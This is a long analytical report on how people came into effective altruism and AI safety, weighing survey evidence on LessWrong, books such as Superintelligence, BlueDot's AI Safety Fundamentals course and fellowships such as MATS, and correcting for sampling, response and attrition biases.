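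People credited books more often when asked what had been important in getting them involved. In 2024, 36.1% of highly engaged respondents credited a book, compared with 18.3% of the less engaged. The published breakdown by race implies that between 21% and 32% of all respondents did, so more people probably credited a book than LessWrong (around 20%). This is the best evidence in the EA Surveys that books matter, but the question didn't ask for titles. If the books were the same ones people named as their first source, most were about giving.

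Authors also reach people who haven't read their books. In 2019, 115 people gave Moss details about a podcast that had introduced them to effective altruism, and 63% of them mentioned MacAskill, while 1% mentioned Bostrom. These people were counted under podcasts rather than books, even if the author was on the podcast to promote a book.

### *Superintelligence* and people who already worked in machine learning

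People with a machine learning background are a harder test of a book's influence, since they already have their own ideas of what AI can do. The little direct evidence about them comes from Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist who helped run the national effective altruism group, took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to find out why others were so worried. She looked on the course's chat server for people who had worked in or studied machine learning before taking up AI safety, and asked what had convinced them.

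Three people first heard of AI safety from different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

A reader replied that Hyvärinen had asked them too, and that they hadn't named *Superintelligence*, although they had read it years before and thought well of it. Hyvärinen explained that she had left them out because they seemed to have become interested in AI safety before machine learning. When she learned that the reader had some academic experience of AI, she said she could have counted them as a fourth case. That would have made the result three out of four, or four out of four if the book had influenced the reader. She had written to only about five people, one of whom never answered, and called the sample "very anecdotal".

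The sample also came from an AI safety course, so it was unlikely to include people whom *Superintelligence* had put off. Hyvärinen was an exception. She gave up on the book in 2019, finished it in 2021 and then took AI risk "way less seriously". She accepted its account of why the first solutions people think of would not be easy to carry out, but found other parts too strange, such as a proposal to approximate the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She liked *Human Compatible* much better because it discussed present-day systems such as recommendation engines, and it persuaded her that there were meaningful ways to approach AI safety. But she thought the work was still far from any method she knew. A friend who researched algorithms read both books, found Russell the more credible author, and decided to stay out of AI safety.

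Her three respondents also don't show that the book replaced other routes into AI safety. At least one had apparently come across the subject on LessWrong, the community around Yudkowsky's writing, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded them, much as Alex Turner had read Yudkowsky's HPMOR a year before the book convinced him.

Reading may have played little part in persuading others. When Hyvärinen asked people around her what they had read before they became convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason. Most of them belonged to one local group, and they may have forgotten what they thought before they started reading. If they remembered correctly, though, a survey could count a book as their way in when it had only added to an interest they already had.

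One survey asked 70 people which arguments on AI risk had convinced them, and their answers might help settle this. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organisers offered to share the anonymised answers privately, but no published results have been found.

### Has the 2025 book brought people into the field?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025, after the 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks and the 2024 EA Survey, so neither could have measured its effect. No known figures show how many of its readers went on to work on AI risk.

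MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising post that December that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Sales don't measure how many people the book brought into the field, since some buyers never read it and others already worked on AI safety. MIRI thought it "early to confidently assess the book's impact". It reported that interviews with the authors had received millions of views and that members of Congress had said the book was valuable to their thinking. It was still looking for someone to measure which of its communications worked.

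Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they hoped to rally "key decision-makers and regular people" to take AI seriously. Recruiting researchers was not the book's main purpose. The book could achieve its aim and still add few people to the field, or bring in people who work more on policy and campaigning than on technical research.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest to a measurement. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of an event about the book at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded.

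The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had known little about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

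This is reasonable evidence that the event changed some minds, at least for the evening. The audience had just heard an author make his case, and some may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own talk. The survey is much weaker evidence about how people enter the field, because Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people had read the book or planned to work on AI risk. Only 13 of the 89 were students, the same number as were retired. Most of the audience also already knew about the subject, since 73 people had heard at least a moderate amount about it and only one had heard nothing.

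The book also reached readers who were already close to the rationality community. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who picked up the book because of Scott Alexander's *Book Review* and had long known LessWrong from a distance. One case doesn't show what share of readers were like this, but a bestseller by the writer of the Sequences, reviewed on the blog that sends LessWrong many of its users, probably attracted many such people.

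80,000 Hours made a video about the book, and its page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* directs viewers to introductory reading, advice on building skills and job listings. The page gives no results for this effort. Someone who found a job this way might well credit 80,000 Hours when a survey asked what had brought them into the field.

### Did books displace the essays?

No evidence supports the claim that books displaced the essays. For effective altruism as a whole, the evidence leans against it, because the share of people arriving through books stayed flat while the share arriving through LessWrong fell. *Superintelligence* also came too late to have started LessWrong's decline, since many core members had stopped posting by around 2013, a year before the book was published.

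AI safety has no comparable series. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, Yudkowsky's writing was still well ahead of Bostrom's and Ord's. This doesn't suggest that the newest entrants had shifted towards books, though it doesn't rule that out. The evidence does suggest that *Superintelligence* persuaded some people who went on to work in the field, including several who had already met the ideas elsewhere.

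The 2025 book could make the distinction harder to draw. According to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the story that appeared on mailing lists and on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong in the 2000s. A newcomer could now learn Yudkowsky's argument about AI from the book without reading any of the Sequences, and a survey that counted all his writing as one item wouldn't show which they had read.

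## Did structured courses replace the essays?

*Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Filan, 2022) found that professional alignment researchers would recommend AGI Safety Fundamentals, a structured course, to newcomers more strongly than any book or series of essays on a list of 24 resources. None of the course's required readings that year was by Yudkowsky. But most people who took it seem to have heard of AI safety somewhere else first. A course can therefore replace the essays as study material for newcomers without becoming how they first hear of the subject.

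### How does the course work?

EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, started the course in 2021. It later became AI Safety Fundamentals, which the non-profit BlueDot Impact now runs. Before the course started, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a reading group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Dewi Erwan, who organised the course, wrote in a retrospective that keen newcomers drifted away from the group because they lacked the background, and that members who already knew a lot gained little from the discussions.

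Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a reading list that would take people through the subject in order. From January to March 2021, he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested it with ten leaders of local AI safety groups. Erwan opened applications to everyone that May.

Participants read for about two hours a week, then meet in groups of four to six for an hour and a half with a facilitator. The organisers group people by how much they already know about machine learning and safety. In the syllabus that EA Cambridge announced in late 2021, the first half covers what AGI would be, why its goals might differ from its makers' and how that could lead to catastrophe. The second half mostly covers proposed technical solutions. Participants then spend about four weeks on a project, such as training a small neural network, summarising a paper or looking for an undiscovered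 flaw in a language model.

Facilitators don't have to be experts. The 15 facilitators who returned a feedback form in 2021 had read an average of 68% of the core readings before the course began.

BlueDot Impact's current technical course has six units, according to a participant's account, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*. People who finish it can apply for a separate 30-hour project course (BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety*).

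### How much of Yudkowsky's writing was on the reading lists?

An early version of the Cambridge syllabus included a little of Yudkowsky's writing, but by 2022 the syllabus included none. The early version survives in *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation, which may differ from the original. The adaptation has 21 required readings, including one by Yudkowsky, "Optimisation and the intelligence explosion", a 2008 essay on why an AI that could improve itself might advance very quickly. Two more of his essays are optional.

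The 2022 list has 35 required readings, not counting an optional introductory week on machine learning, and Yudkowsky wrote none of them. Ngo listed four items by or featuring Yudkowsky under "further readings": two short essays on intelligence, a 2022 post on why Yudkowsky expected AI to end in disaster, and a podcast conversation with Sam Harris. Ngo thought the podcast was probably the best standalone introduction to the risk from AGI, but at 110 minutes it would have taken up nearly a whole week's preparation time.

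Only one of the four items, "The power of intelligence" (2007), dates from the years when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences. Someone could therefore have done all the required reading in 2022 without reading any of the rationality essays.

She would still have met some of Yudkowsky's arguments. Ngo's discussion questions include how far humans are misaligned with evolution, and in his notes he compares an AI's goals with the way people evolved to care about things that merely correlated with having descendants. Yudkowsky had made the same point in "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers". At least three of the required readings also came from people at MIRI, the institute he co-founded. The course therefore replaced his essays on AI more fully than it replaced their ideas.

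The 2022 course contained no replacement for the rest of the Sequences. It had no unit on weighing evidence or noticing one's own biases, the main subjects of the core rationality essays.

The list also moved closer to the machine learning of the time. In 2021 a few participants had found the readings "philosophical" or abstract and wanted more about current systems. By 2022 the required readings included work on language models from that year. That would have left less room for essays from 2008, whatever Ngo thought of them.

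Participants' outlines of BlueDot's recent courses suggest that this shift continued. *Technical AI Safety* (2025) covers filtering training data, training models on human feedback, testing for dangerous behaviour and deception by models. Yudkowsky doesn't appear in this outline or in the account of the six units, but both summarise topics and might not name every author.

### Who took the course?

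Erwan expected about 50 applications in summer 2021 and received 268 (he also gives the figure as 258). He accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The median age was 24.

He had advertised mainly on AI safety mailing lists and to effective altruism groups, where most people had presumably already heard of AI risk. His retrospective lists the usual ways people found the subject: *Superintelligence* and other popular books, effective altruism, LessWrong and other rationality writing, friends, Rob Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety, and various blogs. It gives no numbers, but he clearly saw the course as a second step. He thought that newcomers had no systematic way to get from these introductions to current research, and that they spent months or years reading random blog posts.

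The feedback also suggests that participants already knew about the field before the course. Eighty-three people, about half of those accepted, returned a form afterward. On average, they put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68% and estimated that it had been 57.5% before they started. The increase of about ten points depends on their memory of how they had felt months earlier, because both estimates come from the same form. People who disliked the course were also probably less likely to fill in the form.

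About half of respondents (49%) said the course hadn't changed their view of the risk from AI, while 42% had become more concerned and 5% less. Erwan also published a selection of comments. One participant, who had considered AI safety on and off for five years, said the course convinced them that it wasn't the right career. Another thought they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course. It could have been the decisive influence on this second person even if they had first heard of the subject elsewhere.

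The organisers also had funding to send every applicant a free book related to AI safety. Someone who read *Superintelligence* because she had applied for the course might later name the book as an influence in a survey, and her answer would not show that the course had led her to it.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports on the 342 people who took the course. BlueDot judged from their application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when they joined. By early 2024, after searching for alumni online and surveying them, it counted 123 who worked on AI safety roughly full time. It gives this as 37%, though 123 is 36% of 342.

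BlueDot was assessing its own course and had no comparison group, so many of the 105 people who entered the field after joining might have done so anyway. Still, a large number of entrants had taken the course. If BlueDot's definition of the field is similar to the one 80,000 Hours used to estimate that over a thousand people worked in it full-time in 2025, alumni of a single year's course made up roughly a tenth of the field.

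The course has grown since. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, which summarizes BlueDot's website, reports more than 6,000 alumni. This second-hand figure covers all of BlueDot's courses, including one on biosecurity, so the number who studied AI safety must be smaller.

Many later applicants also arrived with plans. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that the March 2024 applicants BlueDot's assessors had rated "strong yes" were often keener to get into AI safety and had clearer ideas of how they would contribute. They were no more likely than the others to be highly engaged on the course (28% against 30%).

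### What did people recommend to newcomers in 2022?

Filan hosts AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, and originally wanted to find out how useful it was. He then widened the survey to other resources that explain or discuss alignment research or propose new work. He asked other people to promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't flatter the podcast because they knew the survey was his. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped him shape and publicise it. The notice Fran posted on the EA Forum describes him only as "an external collaborator".

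The survey ran in June and July 2022. Filan received 139 entries with information about the respondent but only 99 with usable ratings, because a form error ruined the results of anyone who went back and changed a rating. Of the respondents, 68 said they were trying to move into a technical alignment career, and 30 had paid work in technical alignment research. More people said they were interested in alignment research (109) than said they had heard of AI alignment (95), so some evidently didn't tick every statement that applied to them.

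Respondents rated each resource they had used from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely"). They also rated how likely they would be to recommend it, from 0 (a chance of up to 20%) to 4 (80% or more), first to a friend who was getting into the field and hadn't read widely, and then to a paid alignment researcher.

The table gives average ratings. "Newcomers" are people trying to move into an alignment career, and "professionals" are those with paid research work. Filan published only the top few scores in each category, so some entries are upper limits.

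| Resource | Usefulness, all respondents | Professionals would recommend to newcomers | Newcomers would recommend to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rob Miles's videos | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| *The Alignment Problem* (book) | 2.5 or less | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| *Human Compatible* (book) | 2.5 or less | 2.8 or less | 2.8 |
| *Superintelligence* (book) | 2.6 | 2.8 or less | 2.6 or less |
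| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 or less |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 2.8 or less | 2.6 or less |
| Embedded Agency essays | 2.5 or less | 2.8 or less | 2.6 or less |

An average of 3.7 corresponds to roughly an 84% chance of recommending the course, using the midpoint of each range. The course's lead over Miles's videos could be due to chance in both groups. Among newcomers, its lead over the two best-rated books is unlikely to be due to chance. The only resource newcomers rated higher was a machine learning bootcamp, which scored a perfect 4.0 from just two newcomers.

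The professionals preferred the course even though they had not found it especially useful themselves. On average, they rated its usefulness at 2.5 or less, below AI Safety Camp, Miles's videos and conversations. Presumably they judged it by what they thought a beginner needed.

Professionals were very likely to recommend that their peers talk to researchers (3.7), but less likely to recommend it to newcomers. Filan guessed that conversations explain things less well than prepared material because people improvise, and that beginners may have less access to researchers.

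Embedded Agency is a series of posts by MIRI researchers about agents that are part of the world they reason about. People who spent time solving alignment problems rated it 2.6 for usefulness, and professionals rated it 2.5 as a recommendation to their peers. It didn't reach the top of either list for beginners. This surprised one reader who hoped to move into alignment, because the Alignment Forum had presented the series as introductory.

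The most recommended resources weren't the most widely used. Dividing a resource's total usefulness score by its average gives the number of people who rated it. By this method, about 64 of the 99 respondents in mid-2022 had spent more than half an hour on *Superintelligence*, and about as many on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Fewer than 30 had taken the course, though respondents were keener to send a beginner to it than to *Superintelligence*. A reader, Rohin Shah, used the same method to check the reach of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, and found that at most six of the 30 professionals had read it.

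Filan's list left out both the Sequences and HPMOR. He was looking for guides to alignment research, and most of the rationality essays wouldn't qualify. The list also wasn't exhaustive, and one researcher pointed out that her own collection of AI safety resources was missing. The omission is therefore no evidence that people had stopped reading or recommending the essays. The survey shows that the course did better than books and podcasts in 2022, but it didn't compare the course with the Sequences.

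Filan thought it was hard to draw firm conclusions because the respondents weren't typical and some questions were vague. He also noted that if the few people who use a resource all like it, that doesn't show that others would. People who sign up for and finish a seven-week course have already shown that they like learning that way.

One aim given in the notice was to learn which materials had "previously helped people get into alignment". The questions didn't quite measure this, because a person can find a course extremely useful after she has decided to enter the field, and a book that made her decide can seem dated by the time she fills in a survey.

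### What did applicants say they needed?

Before the course opened to the public, people who wanted to work on AI safety were already asking for something like it. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people into the field, asked them what was holding them back. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials. Only 27 academics and 38 people from industry answered the question about what information they lacked.

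Linda, who had helped run the survey, recalled in a comment that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help or resources that already existed but that they didn't know about. AI Safety Support emailed suggestions to respondents, and the first request it dealt with was for a list of resources. By 2021 there was plenty of writing on AI safety, including the Sequences, but these respondents didn't know where to start or what to read next. A fixed reading list would have solved much of that problem.

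Linda also estimated, from when the responses arrived, that about half of the respondents had come from Rob Miles's audience. This is the closest thing to a figure on how such people first heard of AI safety, but it is a poor proxy because it reflects how they found the survey. Some may have learned about AI risk from LessWrong and then watched Miles for years, and others may have first learned about it from him.

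The analysis also draws on a survey of 61 people about their plans after AGI Safety Fundamentals. Nearly all planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many also wanted to read more or work towards a PhD or another degree, and only two said they would seek funding.

### Where do the fellowships and bootcamps fit in?

By 2026 a newcomer could go from a course to a bootcamp to a research fellowship. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a "first step into AI Safety", and gives a BlueDot or university course as an example.

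ARENA teaches machine learning skills for AI safety at five-week programmes in London. It had 27 in-person participants in September 2025, 29 in January 2026 (ARENA 7.0) and 26 in May 2026 (ARENA 8.0). One of its stated aims is to speed up participants' move into AI safety, which assumes that they have already decided to make it. ARENA judges its success partly by how much participants say they enjoyed the programme, and the average ratings for these three rounds were between 8.8 and 9.7 out of 10.

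The acceptance rate at MATS, which pairs fellows with research mentors, fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or around 5%. Applicants describe their experience and motivation. Someone who had just heard of AI safety would have little chance, because so few applicants are accepted and those on the main research track score lower if their experience is far from the work they want to do.

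In late 2025, 123 former MATS fellows answered a survey about what the programme had done for them. The most common answers were that it had improved their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthened their CV (30), given them professional connections (24) and got them a reference from a mentor (21). None of the listed answers was about becoming interested in AI safety. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

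University groups are different, because students can join their introductory courses knowing nothing about the subject. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with small weekly meetings and no outside work. In autumn 2025, AI Safety Collab gave local groups ready-made courses, facilitator training and optional help with marketing. It reported that 63% of participants had completed earlier rounds.

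There is no known published breakdown of how participants in any of these programmes, or in BlueDot's courses or AI Safety Camp, first heard of AI safety. Most of these programmes have application forms and could find out by adding one question.

### Did courses displace the essays on each measure?

The evidence mostly suggests that courses did not replace the essays as people's first contact with AI safety. The 2021 participants came largely through channels for people who already knew about AI safety, and the bootcamps and fellowships select people with some background. LessWrong did lose ground as a first contact with effective altruism, but mainly to personal contacts and 80,000 Hours. Courses might still be the first contact for some students and for people who try *The Future of AI*, a free two-hour introduction on BlueDot Impact's list of courses, but the number is unknown.

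People's reports of what influenced them don't support the claim either, at least up to 2023. In Open Philanthropy's survey that year, respondents mentioned Yudkowsky's writing more than three times as often as the AGI Safety Fundamentals online course and MATS combined. But the course had been open to the public for only part of the period the survey mainly covered.

The survey may also have counted some of the course's influence under university groups, which had 82 mentions. Many of these groups run reading courses, and by October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was offering organisers the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading lists. A student who had followed Ngo's list with her university group might well have named the group rather than the course. Nobody has published how many of the 82 mentions referred to a course like this. If a quarter did, adding the five people who named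 the online course would bring the total to about 26, much closer to the 37 who named Yudkowsky's writing.

The case that courses replaced the essays is much stronger for what newcomers study. By 2022, they could take a course with a reading list compiled by experts, discuss it with other beginners and finish in two months. Both professionals and newcomers recommended the course highly, and other groups copied it. The Sequences take far longer to read, and most of them aren't about AI. But not everyone had worked through the Sequences before 2021. Erwan describes people picking their way through random blog posts, which suggests that the course mostly replaced unplanned reading that, for some people, had included Yudkowsky's essays.

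The share of LessWrong users who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences stayed at around 40% from 2022 to 2024, while the courses were growing, so there is no sign that courses put regular users off the essays. However, the LessWrong census misses people who took a course and found a job without ever using the site. If many recent entrants did this, the share of people in AI safety who have read the Sequences could have fallen a long way without any survey recording it.

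Some people who enter AI safety through a programme end up posting on LessWrong. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Any who then read the Sequences would be like Maya, who took a course, got a job and read the essays two years later.

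## How far do selection and memory distort the figures?

In 2014, 288 of the 813 effective altruists in the EA Survey (35%) reached the survey through a link on LessWrong. In 2017, only 19 of 856 respondents (2%) did, according to McGeoch and Hurford's *Distribution and Analysis Methodology*. LessWrong's share of first contacts fell steeply over roughly the same period, so part of that fall may only reflect where the organisers advertised the survey.

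### What happens when analysts leave out one source of respondents?

The EA Survey tests for this problem by recalculating its results without the respondents who reached the survey through a particular organisation or blog. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten.

| 2024 result | All respondents | Without people who reached the survey through that source |
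|---|---|---|
| First heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| Named 80,000 Hours as an important influence | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| First heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Named Astral Codex Ten as an important influence | 25.4% | 16.8% |

These figures imply that about 35% of the people who took the survey through 80,000 Hours had also first heard of effective altruism there, compared with 11.5% of everyone else. For Astral Codex Ten the gap is wider, at about 31% against 4.6%. A survey that advertises heavily in one place will therefore include many people who first heard of effective altruism there.

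However, the analysts think that leaving these people out over-corrects, perhaps by a lot. Someone who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours is more likely to read its newsletter, and so more likely to take the survey through its link, even if the survey reaches every group equally well. If every effective altruist took the survey through a link from the source that introduced them, the full results would be right, but the test would cut each source's share to zero.

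Many respondents also follow several sources and use whichever link they see first. If 80,000 Hours had not promoted the survey, some of its readers would have taken it through the EA Forum instead, so 11.5% is probably too low. If 80,000 Hours did bring in too many respondents, the true figure is likely between 11.5% and 15.8%.

Even 11.5% is more than twice the share 80,000 Hours had in 2014 and 2015, so advertising doesn't explain its rise. The recent growth of Astral Codex Ten is much less certain. Its share rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4%, but the whole increase disappears when the analysts leave out people who came through the blog. With the lower figure, LessWrong and the blog together would account for about 11% of first contacts in 2024 instead of about 15%. The rationality community's share may have fallen more since 2018 than the uncorrected figures show, although a fair comparison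 would need the same exclusion for 2018.

### Was LessWrong's share in 2014 too high?

The 2014 organisers announced their survey on LessWrong and in most effective altruist Facebook groups. Slate Star Codex and several organisations also shared it, and it went to mailing lists for people connected with CFAR and MIRI, which both have close ties to LessWrong. The organisers also wanted GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism to distribute it, but neither did, which Hurford and colleagues put down to their own poor planning and those groups' needs. They also worried that they had missed many members of Giving What We Can, because it had 644 members and only 72 respondents reported giving at least 10% of their income. However, many of those members were students who had pledged just 1%.

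Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback, criticised the survey's sampling in a comment on Hurford and colleagues' announcement of the results. LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to members. He compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians through local churches when only the Catholic priest promotes the survey enthusiastically, which would make them appear overwhelmingly Catholic. He would not have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong users by only 5–10%, or very surprised if it had done so by a factor of three.

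A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the true share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and suppose these people were *k* times as likely as others to end up in the survey. For every 100 effective altruists, the sample then contains people from LessWrong and other people in the ratio *kt* to 1 − *t*. The observed share, *s*, is *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*), and solving for the true share gives:

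*t* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

LessWrong's observed share in 2014 was 39.1%, on the basis the survey team uses to compare years. If the survey oversampled people from LessWrong by 10%, the true share was 36.9%. If it oversampled them by a factor of three, Lewis's highest guess, the true share was 17.6%. The factor would have to be about six to bring the share down to the 9.6% found in 2019. Oversampling by a factor of three would therefore explain nearly three quarters of the fall between 2014 and 2019.

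Two other figures from the time suggest that *k* was lower than three. The 2013 LessWrong census found 468 effective altruists, and Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were 1,000 to 2,000 worldwide. If there were 2,000, the survey's LessWrong link reached 288 of the 468 on LessWrong (62%), while its other channels reached 525 of the remaining 1,532 (34%). That would make *k* about 1.8 and LessWrong's true share about 26%. If there were only 1,000, the other channels must have reached nearly everyone else, and the survey did not oversample LessWrong.

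This estimate is crude. The census relied on volunteers too, so LessWrong probably had more than 468 effective altruists, which would make *k* smaller. But some LessWrong users must have taken the survey through Facebook or a friend, which would make it larger. LessWrong users may also have first heard of effective altruism elsewhere. Still, LessWrong would remain the largest source in 2014 unless *k* was above 2.1, because it had 255 first contacts and friends had 119.

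The 2017 survey also suggests that LessWrong's early importance was real. Only 2% of respondents reached the survey through a link on LessWrong, but the site was still the second most common place where respondents had first heard of effective altruism.

The 39.1% was therefore probably too high, which makes the fall between 2014 and 2017 look steeper than it was. The later fall, from 12% in 2018 to 6–7% in 2024, is harder to explain by changes in how the survey was advertised. LessWrong's link was already bringing in few respondents in 2017, and only 27 (0.8%) in 2022, so losing them would have had little effect on the figure.

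Comparing cohorts avoids most of this problem, but advertising could still affect the results if some survey links mostly reach newer members. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities found that around half of those who had joined in 2017 or 2018 named 80,000 Hours as an influence. Readers of a careers newsletter may well be newer to effective altruism than those of an old mailing list, which would exaggerate how much newcomers rely on 80,000 Hours.

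### Who bothers to answer?

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the EA Survey is a sample of volunteers, and that weighting it to represent the whole movement is unlikely to be possible. Election pollsters who reach too few young people can weight their answers more heavily because the census shows how many young people there are, but no such count exists for effective altruists. *Methodology* also gives some rough response rates. About 19% of Giving What We Can's members took the 2018 survey. Informal polls found higher rates in more engaged groups, including 39% in the Oxford offices of several effective altruist organisations, 40% on the EA Forum and 43% among members of local groups.

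The most engaged people may therefore be about twice as likely to take the survey as an ordinary member of Giving What We Can. The ratio could be much larger when they are compared with people who have only read a few articles, since hardly any of those people take it.

The published breakdowns of the 2024 results imply that about 54% of respondents were highly engaged. If highly engaged people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they made up about 37% of the people the survey was meant to describe. Correcting for this would reduce the share who named personal contact as an important influence from 45% to an estimated 39%. The same correction would raise 80,000 Hours' share of first contacts from 15.8% to 16.6%, and Astral Codex Ten's from 8.4% to 9.5%.

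These changes are small, and the analysts reported differences between more and less engaged respondents for some sources but not for LessWrong. Differences in who was willing to answer therefore probably had little effect on LessWrong's decline, unless people from LessWrong have become less willing to take surveys for some other reason.

In 2014 the organisers tried to measure this bias directly. They messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the main effective altruism Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents from that group, but a sample of 28 could miss even large differences, and the people who replied may have been unusual too.

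Comparisons with other surveys give mixed results. Effective altruists who came to the 2014 survey from LessWrong were older than those in the LessWrong census a few months earlier, and fewer of them were students (33% compared with 46%). In 2017 the match with a survey of 5,500 Slate Star Codex readers was better, but that could be because the same kind of person volunteers for both surveys.

The LessWrong census has a more serious problem of this kind. In 2024, 51.7% of respondents had taken an earlier census, and 27.1% had written a post that made the site's front page. Screwtape did not believe that 27% of LessWrong users had done so, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who takes the census. Astral Codex Ten's survey had 5,982 respondents that year, more than 20 times as many as the LessWrong census. The blog emails every subscriber about its survey, whereas the census depends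 more on people noticing it.

Someone who has read several hundred essays is probably more willing than a casual visitor to fill in a long form about the site. The formula for the 2014 EA Survey applies here too, but *k* is now the census response rate of people who have read all of the Sequences divided by the rate of those who haven't.

| Census | Observed share of complete readers | True share if *k* = 1.5 | True share if *k* = 2 | True share if *k* = 3 |
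|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 23.4% | 16.9% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| 2024 | 41.1% | 31.8% | 25.9% | 18.9% |

Nobody knows the value of *k*. The EA Survey's response rates suggest that a ratio of two is possible, but they come from a different community and compare different groups. The share of all LessWrong users who have read the Sequences could easily be half the 2024 census figure or less.

The trend is more reliable than the level, because correcting for a constant bias would lower both figures but still leave a rise. If the true share had stayed the same since 2011, *k* would have to be about 2.3 times as large in 2024 as in 2011, whatever its value was then. A change that large is possible, given how much turnout had fallen, but the share held steady in 2023 when turnout tripled, which is evidence against it.

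The same uncertainty applies to the level of any figure from a survey that anyone could fill in, including AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is the exception, because about 90% of the people invited to take it responded.

### People who have left

A survey of current members can't reach people who have left effective altruism or stopped reading LessWrong. If people who came through one source tend to stay longer than others, the survey will overstate the share who entered that way.

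Suppose that LessWrong always introduces 20% of new effective altruists, and that after ten years these people are twice as likely as the rest to still be involved. In a survey, LessWrong would then account for about 20% of the newest members but 33% of those who joined ten years ago. Its share of new recruits would appear to have fallen even though it had stayed the same.

Attrition could therefore explain part of the decline that the EA Surveys show, but probably not all of it. People leave gradually, so attrition should produce a gradual decline from older members to newer ones. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* instead shows LessWrong falling from the top three sources to outside the top five between the 2015 and 2016 cohorts. Rankings can exaggerate small changes, but a year or two of unequal attrition would hardly account for a fall of several places.

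The 2014 survey also relied heavily on LessWrong for respondents but had lost few early members, while the later surveys relied less on LessWrong but had lost more early members. The 2014 survey and the later ones all found that LessWrong had introduced a large share of the early members, and neither bias alone would explain that agreement.

A better test would track people who joined in the same year across several surveys. For example, if those from LessWrong stay longer, their share of the 2012 joiners should rise from one survey to the next. The organisers have published online the anonymised answers to the 2014, 2015 and 2017 surveys, so anyone could check this for the early years.

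On LessWrong, complete readers of the Sequences rose from 26% of those who answered in 2012 to about 41% in 2024. The departure of people who disliked the Sequences could in principle account for the whole rise. If all the complete readers had stayed, half of the others had left, and nobody new had arrived, the share would have risen to 41% without anyone reading another essay.

In 2024, 78% of the respondents who said how long they had been in the community gave ten years or less, so most of them could not have taken the 2012 census. Attrition could explain the whole rise only if a large share of the non-readers in each later group of newcomers had also left. It more likely added to the effect of people having had more time to read.

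The surveys of people working on catastrophic risks also miss those who left the field. Someone who entered AI safety through the essays in 2012 and left in 2016 would not appear in them, nor would someone who came through a university group and left after a year. It isn't clear which route lost more people, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

### People who never joined the community

Many people who know about effective altruism never take its survey, and the limited evidence suggests that they hear about it in different ways from those who do. In 2023 Leaf, which runs programmes for British teenagers, asked those it had offered places whether they had already heard of effective altruism, and how. Sixty-three of the 120 who filled in the form, all aged 15 to 18, said they had. Leaf's organiser sorted their written answers twice, first by the main or earliest source and then by every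 source they mentioned.

| Source | Main or earliest source | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf itself | 14 (22%) | 18 (29%) |
| Non-Trivial, another programme for teenagers | 7 (11%) | 8 (13%) |
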